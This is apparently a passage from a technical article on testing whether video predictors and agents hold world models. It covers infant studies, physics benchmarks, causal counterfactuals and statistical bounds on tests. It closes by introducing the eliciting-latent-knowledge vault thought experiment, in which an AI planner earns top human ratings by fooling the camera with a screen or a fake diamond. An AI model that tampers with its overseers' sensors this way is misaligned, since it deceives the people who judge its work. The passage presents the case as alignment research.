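The compression test is the easiest to use elsewhere, because a tester only has to know that two histories end in the same state, not what should happen next. Suppose two recordings show a robot sliding a cup to the middle of a table, once from the left and once from the right. Once the cup is at rest, a predictor should forecast the same result in both cases when someone pours water into it. It is hard to be sure that two states really are the same. A kettle that has just boiled can look identical to a cold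 one, and a good predictor should give different forecasts for the two. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this problem by copying the state exactly.

Vafa and colleagues designed their tests for worlds with a finite number of states and no chance events. They suspect that the ideas extend to richer worlds but leave this to later work. If outcomes were continuous and uncertain, a tester would have to compare probability distributions instead of lists of allowed continuations, and decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

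An adversarial search also needs a reliable way to detect failures. A chess program recognises illegal moves without error, but the AI judge in STEVO-Bench agreed with individual people only about 80% of the time on whether a hidden event had progressed. A search through thousands of changes would find clips that such a judge wrongly marks as failures as well as clips in which the generator really fails, so people would have to check the results.

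Editing a latent state requires even more human judgement. Someone has to choose the variable in advance, and a failed test shows only that the model doesn't use that variable, not what it uses instead. Training a probe requires labelled examples, which in an open world usually have to come from people. Those labels don't determine what should happen after an edit. Othello's rules give the legal moves even for a board that could never occur, but if a researcher edits a predictor's latent state so that a full cup is lying on its side, people have to say where the water should go.

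## Comparing models with people under the same changed conditions

When no explicit rules determine the outcome of a change, a tester has to find out what people expect. Psychologists ask people to predict an outcome, such as when a hidden ball will reach a line, or to rate how plausible a video looks. With infants, who can't answer questions, they time how long the infant looks at an event or watch what the infant reaches for. Researchers have adapted most of these methods to test models, and the choice of method affects the results for both people and models.

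### Infants reaching in the dark

In *Object Representation Guides Infants' Reaching in the Dark*, Clifton, Rochat and colleagues (1991) tested 32 infants aged about six and a half months. The infants first reached in the light for two hoops, one 30 cm across and one 5 cm. One hoop rattled and the other jingled, so the infants could tell them apart in the dark. They touched the hoop on 95% of trials in the light and 45% in the dark. When they did reach it in the dark, they tended to bring both hands forward together for the large hoop and lead with one hand for the small one, as they had in the light. The large hoop's sound came from its top, but the infants touched its sides and bottom more often, so they weren't simply reaching toward the sound. They seem to have remembered the size of an object they couldn't see.

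Infants move less in the dark anyway, so the drop from 95% to 45% doesn't mean that they forgot the hoop half the time. Shinskey and Munakata (2003), in *Are infants in the dark about hidden objects?*, dealt with this by adding trials without a toy. They hid a silent toy from 32 infants of the same age, either by switching off the lamp or by covering the toy with a cloth. In the dark, the infants searched more when there was a toy than when there wasn't. With the cloth, they searched slightly less when there was a toy, but that difference could be due to chance. They searched more with the cloth overall, so comparing only the toy trials could have been misleading. Like the change gap, this design measures how much a response shifts and ignores its overall level.

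The age at which infants seem to know that hidden objects still exist therefore depends on the measure. In the earlier studies that Shinskey and Munakata reviewed, infants looked longer at impossible disappearances from 3 to 5 months, reached for objects in the dark from 5 to 7 months, and searched reliably under covers only from 8 to 10 months. Younger infants may know the toy is there but be unable to plan to lift the cloth and then grab it, or their memory of the toy may be too weak to compete with the sight of the cloth. In *Disappearing Décalage*, Shinskey (2012) hid objects in liquid so that the action was equally simple in the light and in the dark. Infants then searched equally in both conditions, and the results partly supported both explanations.

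Researchers can also remove an input channel when testing infants. *Sound Effects* (Shinskey) describes six-month-olds who retrieved a toy hidden by darkness if it made a sound, but not if it was silent. When a cover hid the toy, they didn't retrieve it in either case. This fits the idea, tested in *The Sound of Darkness* (Shinskey, 2008), that darkness only weakens a memory while a visible cover competes with it. Infants in the 2003 experiment did search for silent toys in the dark, but there a hand only had to enter the toy's space to count as a search.

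A tester who used only the cloth test would have concluded that six-month-olds don't know where a hidden toy is. Similarly, a video generator may still encode a hidden event internally even if, in its videos, water stops pouring once it is behind a curtain.

### Looking longer at the impossible

In an experiment that Clifton and colleagues describe, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon showed three- and four-month-old infants a screen that rotated backwards towards an object. The infants looked much longer when the screen passed through the place where the object had stood than when it stopped there. This is the violation-of-expectation method, in which researchers show a possible and an impossible event that are otherwise as similar as possible, and treat extra looking as a sign of surprise.

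Infants may look longer for other reasons. A screen that passes through the object also moves further, and infants might like watching it move. Researchers reduce this problem by first repeating ordinary versions of the event until the movement is familiar, but they still disagree about what looking time shows. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* measured pupil size instead and found expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* contrasts success in looking studies at 3.5 months with a well-known mistake at nine months, when infants often search for a toy where they found it before, even though they have just watched someone hide it somewhere else.

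### From looking time to prediction error

A video predictor has no gaze to time, so researchers use its prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. At each step $t$, the model forecasts the latent features $\hat{z}_t$ of the coming frames. When those frames arrive, its encoder computes their actual features $z_t$, and the surprise is the distance between the two:

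$$S_t = d(\hat{z}_t, z_t).$$

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind this measure. If a model's predictions reflect real physics, possible videos should surprise it less than impossible ones.

On *IntPhys* (2018), a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA had the higher error for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. It scored 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. Untrained networks, a model that predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video all scored close to chance. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so these scores are upper estimates. V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks on several properties, including whether solid objects block one another.

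*IntPhys* also collected judgements from 540 people. V-JEPA did at least as well as the people did on every property, and both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) at Meta then made the scenes more realistic in *IntPhys 2*, a set of 1,416 videos with shadows, detailed backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. In every scene, something goes out of view. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick obstacle on it or is clear, and the ball either swerves or carries straight on. Swerving is possible only if the obstacle is there, and carrying straight on is possible only if the path is clear. Each movement therefore appears once as a possible event and once as an impossible one. A model whose error depended only on the movement would get one pair right and the other wrong,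 and score 50%.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | Not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Bordes and colleagues suggest that the models can't remember objects long enough, because objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2 than in earlier benchmarks. Xie and Alanwar's results fit this explanation, since they quickly lost track of the hidden ball in V-JEPA 2's predictions. Memory may not be the only problem, since the scores stayed near chance even when the camera didn't move.

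The models and people weren't tested in quite the same way. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% corresponds to 291 of the 506 pairs in the main set, which suggests that it only had to pick the impossible video from each pair. People rated one video at a time on a four-point scale. Judging single videos is harder for a predictor because some scenes are difficult to forecast even when nothing impossible happens, and Bordes and colleagues found that the predictors did even worse on single videos. They also report each model's best result from about a dozen settings on the main set.

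The human scores come from a majority vote of three raters. If raters made mistakes independently and every video were equally hard, individuals would need to be right only about 89% of the time for the vote to be right 96.4% of the time. Real raters probably struggle with the same videos, so individual accuracy would be between those two figures. The difference between individual and majority-vote accuracy is therefore far too small to explain a gap of nearly 40 points. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

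Hristov and colleagues tried to have V-JEPA 2 judge clips of a falling sphere as the human raters did. They labelled a clip impossible if the model's error was above a single threshold, which they had chosen on separate scenes. With possible and impossible clips weighted equally, this method was right 53.9% of the time, and it wrongly labelled about 69% of the possible clips impossible. A smaller version of the model usually had a higher error on clips frozen on one frame than on the same clips with the objects moving, though a person wouldn't call a still picture a violation of physics.

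So a low score on a surprise test can mean that the model hasn't learned the physics or that its error is a poor measure of surprise. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal features of three families of video model. They found physical information in all three, mainly in the middle and later layers. The classifiers varied in how well they could read this information, and the researchers conclude that intuitive physics isn't one uniform ability in these models.

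### Exploring a world and then changing it

Tests in which people watch videos reveal little about how they would act in a changed environment. To measure this, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol called WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. A person or model first explores an environment with no goal or reward, restarting as often as they like, and then attempts a task in an altered version. The protocol scores only behaviour, so the same test works for people and any kind of model.

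AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds made of coloured squares, including simulated plants, sandcastles and the game of Nim. Each has three tasks, for a total of 129:

- Fill in the hidden part of a final picture by choosing one of six options.
- Notice when one of the world's rules changes, and report the moment it happened.
- Take a series of actions that produces a given arrangement of squares.

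Models did worst on the rule-change task, a perturbation test in which the subject has to discover what the tester changed.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People scored 90.2% overall, while the best model, o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, tested later, scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on hidden pictures, 19.8% on rule changes and 55.8% on planning. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so these figures don't show how large the gap is now.

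The 90.2% reflects better-than-average human performance. About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort. On an all-or-nothing task, this counts a problem as solved if at least five of the 20 people solved it. Each model had only one attempt. A model with a 25% chance of solving each such task would average 25% with one attempt, but about 60% with 20 attempts scored the way the human ones were. Running each model 20 times and scoring it that way would be fairer.

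The planning score should also be compared with that of a random agent, which reached the goal with an average probability of 40% when given 1,000 steps. That is not far below Opus 4.6's 55.8%, though Opus 4.6 may have used far fewer steps.

People explored differently from the models. About an eighth of the distinct actions people tried were restarts, and another eighth were pauses to see what would happen if they did nothing. Restarts and pauses together made up less than 7% for each of the original five models, and Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart at all in 31 of the 43 environments. After a restart, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would. In some cases, models identified that the altered world contradicted the rules they had learned but still answered according to the old rules.

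Warrier and colleagues think much of the human advantage comes from better experiments and a greater willingness to revise beliefs, but they haven't tested whether making models restart more often would help. People saw coloured pictures that moved in real time, while the models read lists of colour names and had unlimited time, so the changed conditions weren't really the same for both.

A model can score low on AutumnBench even if it has learned the rules of an environment correctly, because the tasks also require planning and working out what is hidden. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that had the exact rules of every environment, and it still scored well below people on all three tasks.

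### Choosing between near-identical futures

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tests perception and prediction separately. Its benchmark, WM-ABench, has over 100,000 multiple-choice questions from six simulators. In a prediction question, the model sees a scene and an action and chooses the picture that shows what happens next. The wrong pictures come from the same simulator but with a different action or starting scene, so they look very similar to the right one.

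The paper's versions differ in how many models and experiments they include. One version covers 660 experiments on 15 models. The most recent of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered only 100 questions per task. For each task, three people answered 50 questions, and the human score was based on their majority answers.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sizes of two objects | 100% | 93% |
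| Predict the view after a driving action | 85% | 98% |
| Predict the result of several steps of navigation | 43.8% | 90.0% |
| Predict the result of two collisions at once | 40.2% | 84.0% |

The newer models matched people at judging still scenes but did worse than people at predicting changes, especially changes that combined several actions or objects. The last two figures come from the main set of older models.

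Misperceiving the starting scene doesn't seem to explain the models' prediction errors. When Gao and colleagues looked only at questions where four models had perceived the scene correctly, the models' accuracy at predicting falls, slides and collisions was at most about four percentage points higher than usual, and sometimes lower. Performance also varied with the simulator. Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator and 59.2% in another. Models also tended to rate blue objects as faster than green ones, which suggests that they don't represent colour and speed independently.

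### Whose expectations?

People got 16% of the questions about combined collisions wrong. A model that always predicted the true outcome would therefore disagree with the human majority on those questions. A tester who used the human answers as the answer key would count those correct predictions as errors.

In IntPhys, people made more mistakes as the number of objects increased, even though there were fewer objects than people can theoretically track. The researchers put this down to limited attention and recommend human answers as a second reference next to the physical truth. Some human errors are more systematic. Suppose someone standing still drops a ball from a height of 1 m. It lands directly below their hand. Now they drop it while walking at 1.5 m/s. Many people expect it to land directly below the point where the walker let go, a familiar mistake in physics teaching. In fact the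 ball keeps moving forward while it falls. Ignoring air resistance, the fall takes

$$t = \sqrt{2h/g} = \sqrt{2 \times 1 / 9.8} \approx 0.45 \text{ s},$$

so the ball lands about 0.68 m further on. Suppose that everyone a tester asks makes the usual mistake. Predictor D forecasts the true landing point, and predictor E forecasts what these people expect. The table gives each landing point as a distance ahead of the point of release.

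| Predictor | Standing still | Walking | Change gap from lay expectation | Change gap from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 m | 0.68 m | 0.68 m | 0 m |
| E | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0.68 m |

D's prediction matches the facts and what a physicist would predict, but not lay intuition, so whether D passes depends on which of these three standards the test uses. The facts are the right standard for a robot that has to catch the ball. Lay intuition matters for testing whether bystanders can anticipate what the robot will do.

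Most people have no expectations about unfamiliar sensors to compare with a model's predictions. Someone who has never used lidar can't say how its readings change when a glass door closes in front of it. An engineer would probably expect much of the laser light to pass through, so that the lidar still detects the wall behind. But the angle and coating of the glass affect the result, so the engineer could be wrong about a particular door, and the tester should measure what the lidar does. In some scenes, even an expert can't tell from the sensor readings what happened.

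To test whether a predictor represents a scene in a way people would recognise, it is best to start with changes whose outcomes lay people and experts both predict correctly, such as a ball rolling on in the dark. A failure then can't be explained by human error. Cases that people often get wrong, such as the walker's ball, are useful afterwards because they show whether the predictor follows the physics or the common misconception.

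### Scoring against a spread of answers

Even when people are broadly right, they don't all give the same answer. Let $Y$ be the answer of a randomly chosen person, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If a model forecasts a single value $x$, its expected squared distance from that person's answer is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - Y)^2\big] = (x - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Disagreement between people limits how close any model can get, because a forecast that matches their average response exactly still has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, the variance of their responses. The mean squared difference between two randomly chosen people is $2\sigma^2$. A model can therefore be closer to a typical person than people are to one another, even if it has no information that people lack.

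Yes-or-no answers work the same way. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, two randomly chosen people agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. A model that answers yes agrees with a random person 80% of the time, the highest rate possible. This may be why Gemini agreed with individual annotators on hidden progress in STEVO-Bench more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

An average can also hide disagreement between two groups. If half the people expect the walker's ball to land at 0 m and half at 0.68 m, the mean is 0.34 m, where nobody expects it to land. A model that forecast 0.34 m would have the lowest possible squared error and, because it matches the mean, a change gap of zero. But the Wasserstein distance used for the level gap is 0.34 m for this forecast, and zero for a model that gives each of the two landing points a 50% chance.

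When a model gives probabilities, a tester can score it by averaging the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's answer. On the question with 80% yes answers, a model that gives yes a probability of 80% scores −0.50, the best possible score. A model that gives yes a probability of 99% scores −0.93, even though yes is the more probable answer in both models. The best possible score is closer to zero when people agree more, so a tester should report it alongside the model's score.

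For a whole set of conditions, the usual measure is the correlation between the model's forecasts and the average human answers. To estimate its ceiling, the tester splits the people into two random halves, averages the answers in each half, and calculates the correlation $r_h$ between the two sets of averages. If people's errors are independent, the highest correlation a perfect model of the underlying average could expect is

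$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2r_h}{1 + r_h}}.$$

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the ceiling is about 0.87, and a model that correlates at 0.8 with the human averages has little room to improve. Asking more people raises the ceiling because their random errors average out. Mistakes that most people share remain in the average, so a model could reach the ceiling and still put the walker's ball in the wrong place.

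## What a passed test can prove: results from causal theory and statistics

A predictor that passes 300 perturbation tests may still fail the next one, though passing more tests makes that less likely. It may also model the causes of events incorrectly in a way that no number of tests would reveal, as a small example from causal theory shows.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A ball drops onto a peg and bounces left or right. Let $Y = 1$ if it goes right and $Y = 0$ if it goes left. Let $X = 1$ if the lamp in the room is on and $X = 0$ if it is off. A hidden fair coin $U$, with value 0 or 1, stands for tiny differences in how the ball meets the peg. The tester sets the lamp without knowing $U$.

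In model A, the lamp makes no difference and $Y = U$. In model B, $Y = X \text{ XOR } U$, so $Y$ equals $U$ when the lamp is off and the opposite of $U$ when it is on.

| Hidden coin | A, lamp off | A, lamp on | B, lamp off | B, lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Left |

In both models, the ball goes right half the time whatever the lamp is doing, so for either value of $x$

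$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = P(Y=1 \mid do(X=x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A tester could record a billion drops without finding any difference between the two models. They forecast equally well, and both pass a perturbation test on the lamp because they match people's expectation that the share of balls going right will stay the same.

Suppose the lamp was off and the ball went right, so the coin must have been 1. If the lamp had been on, this ball would still have gone right under model A but left under model B. People would agree with A, since lamps don't affect where balls go. The models disagree in this way about every drop.

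A high-speed camera that recorded how the ball hit the peg would resolve the ambiguity, because the tester could then check whether balls that hit the peg in the same way go to the same side with the lamp on and off. The ambiguity therefore concerns only what nobody records, but almost every real scene includes something unrecorded. A similar problem affects modules that report the information in a predictor, since two of them can agree on every case people can check and still differ on others.

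Observation alone leaves even more questions unanswered. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. A tester who switches off the lamp is intervening and so avoids this limit, but still faces the one in the coin example.

### The same luck in both branches

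A counterfactual changes one thing about an event and keeps everything else the same, including the hidden part. If the tester drops a second ball with the lamp on, that ball comes with a new coin, so in both models it goes to a different side from the first ball half the time. With the same coin, the side would never change in model A and would always change in model B. To test a counterfactual, the tester therefore has to copy the simulator's hidden random draws as well as the visible scene.

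It seems natural to do the same with a video generator, by fixing its random seed and changing only the action. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that this needn't give the right answer if the generator learned only from factual transitions, which record what followed the one action that someone took. Suppose the generator draws noise $\varepsilon$ and turns it into the outcome $T_a(\varepsilon)$ for action $a$. Let $G_a$ be a relabelling of the noise that leaves its distribution unchanged. A second generator that uses

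$$\tilde{T}_a = T_a \circ G_a$$

gives every outcome the same probability as before, for every action. But if the relabelling differs between actions, the same noise now pairs different outcomes. Swapping heads and tails only when the lamp is on, for example, turns model A into model B.

Factual transitions can establish how probable each outcome is under each action, but not which outcomes under different actions belong to the same event. More data, a larger network or a perfect likelihood score would not show which pairing is right.

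Even the probabilities depend on how people collected the data. The records have to cover the actions in question, and whoever chose the actions must not have used information that the model lacks. A skipper who feels an unrecorded current and steers against it breaks the second condition, because the recorded headings then carry information about the current.

### Using the outcome that occurred

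*Counterfactual World Models* also describes an assumption under which one observed outcome is nearly enough. A boat steers east, and its predictor, which can't see the current, forecasts that it will end up 10 m east of where it started. It actually ends up 10 m east and 2 m south. For a northward heading, the predictor would have forecast 10 m north. If the current pushes the boat equally whatever its heading, the boat would have ended up 8 m north. In general, for an observed outcome $z$ under action $a$, the estimate for another action $a'$ is

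$$\hat{z}(a') = z + \mu(a') - \mu(a),$$

where $\mu$ is the predictor's average forecast. This takes two forecasts and one addition, with no retraining.

The assumption is that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. Over a short time $h$, the state $s$ then changes by approximately

$$s_{t+h} = s_t + h\,[v(s_t, a) + b(s_t, \varepsilon)] + O(h^2),$$

where $v$ is the effect of the action and $b$ the effect of the disturbance. Subtracting the result for one action from the result for another cancels $b$. The disturbance can alter the effect of the action only by first moving the boat somewhere else, which takes time and so appears only in the $h^2$ term.

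With exact average forecasts, the mean squared error of the estimate equals the variance, across disturbances, of the effect of switching actions. Dividing this error by the variance of the outcome under the new action gives a ratio $\rho$. When $\rho$ is below 1, using the observed outcome gives a more accurate estimate than ignoring it. For separate forces, the squared error is at most $4C^2h^4$, where $h$ is the duration and $C$ bounds the second-order terms. If the disturbance also moves the outcome noticeably, $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $h^2$, so halving a short duration cuts $\rho$ to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no method with the same information can improve on this rate across all such systems.

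The researchers tested the method on images from four simulators, including a robot hand and a vessel of moving liquid, each with hidden faults such as an offset in a motor's target. The simulators could replay an event with the same fault and a different action, which gave the true counterfactual. The predictors explained 38–46% of the variation in those outcomes on their own and 86–96% with the correction. For these figures, the researchers applied the correction to physical quantities such as joint angles, which a readout trained on labelled frames extracts from the image features. Correcting the features directly, without labels, gave 73–94%.

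A reference forecaster with access to the whole simulator, but not to what had happened in the event, explained only 49–51%. When the researchers gave the method an outcome from a different event, it explained at most 6%. The gain therefore comes from the information that the observed outcome contains about that event's hidden fault. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the method needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

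The method fails when its assumption is false. A hidden weight pulling on the robot hand caused little trouble, and the corrected forecasts explained 87–89% of the variation. But when a worn motor delivered only part of each command, larger commands suffered larger losses, and the correction lowered the variation explained from 41–42% to 11% or less. The method also failed for a block that a pusher might or might not touch, because a small disturbance can determine whether they make contact. For the boat, the method performed worse as the eddies in the current shrank, because the two headings then led through water moving in different directions.

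In the coin example, the average forecast is one half whether the lamp is on or off, so the method always predicts that the ball would have gone to the same side. This is right every time in model A and wrong every time in model B. In model B, switching the lamp changes $Y$ by $+1$ or $-1$. This change has a variance of 1, while $Y$ has a variance of $\tfrac{1}{4}$, so $\rho = 4$.

Engineers can sometimes detect a problem from factual data. If outcomes vary more under large commands than under small ones, the disturbance probably scales with the command. But equal variation doesn't show that $\rho$ is small, because the outcomes in model B vary equally with the lamp on and off. To establish that $\rho$ is small, engineers need to know how the disturbance enters the system, have a simulator, or try two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

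### What success in many conditions implies

Other theorems show what an agent, a system that chooses actions, must have learned to succeed in many conditions. Success here means low regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, if an agent has low regret under a very large set of changes, its decisions under those changes determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. Each change resets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, such as fixing the temperature or moving an object. Blanking one of the agent's inputs also counts as a change, and the set includes every random mixture of changes. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and with no regret the decisions determine the model exactly.

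The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program decides whether to issue a frost alert. An alert gains 3 points on average under a clear sky and loses 1 under cloud. If the sky is clear with probability $p$, an alert is worth $3p - (1-p)$ points, so the best decision changes at $p = \tfrac{1}{4}$. A tester who sees the program switch there learns that the gain is three times the loss. Repeating this with many mixtures of conditions yields the whole causal model.

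The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment, and that the decision not change anything in the environment that affects the score. Labelling an image meets the second condition, but driving a car doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like driving, though they don't prove it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the world. The agent faces many goals in one environment, rather than many changes to the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules never change. The agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

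Suppose a robot's grip works 70% of the time. The tester tells the robot to commit itself at the start to one of two outcomes, either at most $k$ successful grips in ten attempts or more than $k$. A capable robot chooses "more than $k$" up to $k = 6$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 7$. The switch reveals roughly how reliable the grip is before the robot has gripped anything. Longer sequences give a finer estimate. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

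$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error in the estimated probability is at most 7.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.47 points, nearly five times the event's probability. The agent can therefore meet the requirement without having learned how likely rare events are. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the behavior of even an optimal agent of this kind.

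### Why a set of tests doesn't meet the assumptions

No tester can check every goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs far fewer, roughly $n$ goals for each combination of starting state, action and next state, where $n$ is the number of steps in a sequence. Their experiment used a world with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 such combinations, so sequences of 50 steps would need about 100,000 goals. A computer can feasibly check that many, but the number of combinations grows with the number of states, and an 8-by-8 image of black and white pixels has about 18 billion billion possible states.

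Good performance on average is easier to establish than good performance on every goal. In the 20-state experiment, every agent failed some goals completely, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem of this kind, which also covers agents that act partly at random. With one of its constants set to $\tfrac{1}{4}$, it says that an average regret of $\bar\delta$ on the diagnostic goals limits the average error to

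$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{n}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta + O(1/n).$$

An average can hide a large error in the one case a tester cares about. If an agent were completely wrong about one of the 2,000 transitions, the average error would rise by only 0.0005.

The assumption of a fully visible world is a bigger problem, because perturbation tests are mostly about things that the sensors can't detect. Nayebi explains that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations on every goal up to a given length. In that setting, low regret forces an agent's memory to separate only the histories that the tests clearly separate. Cifuentes extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but Nayebi points out that the goals in that result are still fully observed, so whoever scores the agent would still have to know where the hidden ball really was.

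The conclusions also concern only the true probabilities of transitions between states, which an agent could encode in a form no person would recognise, so they don't show that the agent understands the world as people do. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan. The recovered models also cover only interventions. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action does doesn't generally determine counterfactuals, unless the outcomes involve no chance.

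So even a test suite that satisfied every assumption would not distinguish model A from model B. A smaller suite can support a statistical claim about how often the predictor fails.

### How many passes are enough?

Let $p$ be the probability that the predictor fails a randomly drawn test. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have had only a 5% chance:

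$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996. Thirty passes bound the failure rate at 9.5%, 300 at about 1% and 3,000 at about 0.1%. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a robot that relies on 10,000 forecasts a day could then act on 100 wrong ones.

Similar tests provide less evidence than independent ones. If 300 tests consist of 30 small variations on each of ten scenes, and the predictor tends to pass or fail all the variations of a scene together, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300. Passing ten independent tests out of ten shows only that the failure rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence.

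The bound is also looser for any one kind of condition. If 300 tests are spread evenly over six kinds of event and all pass, each kind has 50 passes and a bound of about 6%. The bound on each kind rises to about 9% if the 95% guarantee must cover all six at once.

Above all, the bound holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a predictor fails whenever a scene contains a mirror, and one test scene in 1,000 does. There is a 74% chance that 300 tests will include no mirrors, so the predictor could pass them all. If it is then used in a hotel where a fifth of the scenes contain mirrors, it will fail at least 20% of the time. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. Tests drawn from the same data would miss them too.

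An adversary searching for failures doesn't pick test cases at random either, which is how the search in the chess study found illegal moves that were rare in ordinary games.

Two common problems weaken the bound further. If developers fix the failures they find and run the same tests again, the second set of results is weak evidence about new cases. And if the judge detects only a share $c$ of real failures, the bound becomes $3/(cn)$, so it doubles when the judge misses half of them.

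### What a failure proves

One genuine failure disproves the claim that a predictor always responds to changes as people expect, but finding the cause takes more work. The expected result depends on the predictor representing the scene properly, the change reaching it in a form it can process, people's expectations being right, and the measurement capturing the forecast. A failed test shows only that at least one of these conditions was not met.

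A failed test is weaker evidence against a world model the more often other faults cause failures. Suppose a predictor with a sound world model passes a test 95% of the time and one that relies on a shortcut passes 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the sound model by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a failure multiplies the odds against it by 0.40/0.05, or 8. If black frames also make any predictor fail in 30% of trials, the failure rates rise to about 34% for the sound model and 58% for the shortcut. A failure then multiplies the odds against the sound model by only about 1.7.

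To check the predictor whose rolling ball seemed to stop while the lights were out, a tester should repeat the trial several times with the lights on and off, because a predictor that samples its forecasts will sometimes get a bad one by chance. Hiding the ball behind a screen instead of turning off the lights would show whether the darkness was the cause, since blank inputs can produce errors for reasons unrelated to the scene. The tester should also roll a real ball in the dark and measure where it ends up, in case people's expectations are wrong.

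The choice of measurement can also cause a failure. In the underwater-vehicle simulator, the correction from *Counterfactual World Models* was exact, with $\rho = 0$, when the researchers scored the sine of the vehicle's pitch. When they scored the cosine of the same angle, $\rho$ was 1.67 and the correction did worse than ignoring the outcome. The cosine is the same whether the nose points up or down by a given angle, so it doesn't show which way the disturbance tilted the vehicle.

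A good safeguard is to run the test on something that already has the right answers. For the block that the pusher might miss, the researchers replaced the learned predictor with exact averages from the simulator. The correction still explained only 5.6% of the variation on one measure and did worse than a constant guess on two others, so flaws in a learned predictor could not have caused the failure. Similarly, the program that had every rule of AutumnBench scored well below people, so a low score there can't by itself show that a model has the rules wrong. Richens and colleagues make the same point about agents, which may have learned a good world model and still fail because they plan badly.

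The predictor also can't learn the answers to some questions from its data. Marking the predictor wrong about where one particular ball would have gone with the lamp on shows that it lacks an assumption people make, such as that lamps don't steer balls, but not that it misread its data.

If the ball still reappears in the wrong place after all these checks, and does so in the dark, behind screens and with the camera turned away, the best explanation is that the forecasts don't track hidden balls. The predictor may still represent the ball internally, as V-JEPA 2's encoder did.

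## When the sensors themselves mislead: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

When a ball rolls through the dark, a tester can turn the lights back on and see on camera where it went, but only if the camera works. If someone has taped a photograph over the lens, the camera records the photograph, and a predictor that forecasts the recording perfectly can still be useless for finding the ball.

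### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with a thought experiment. A diamond sits in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecasts by how safe the diamond looks. Another model learns to predict their ratings, and a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted rating.

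Some of the best-rated plans keep robbers out. Others put up a screen that shows a picture of the diamond, or replace the diamond with a fake. All of these plans produce the same footage, so they get the same rating. Every forecast here is accurate, so this problem is different from the one where a planner exploits a predictor's errors.

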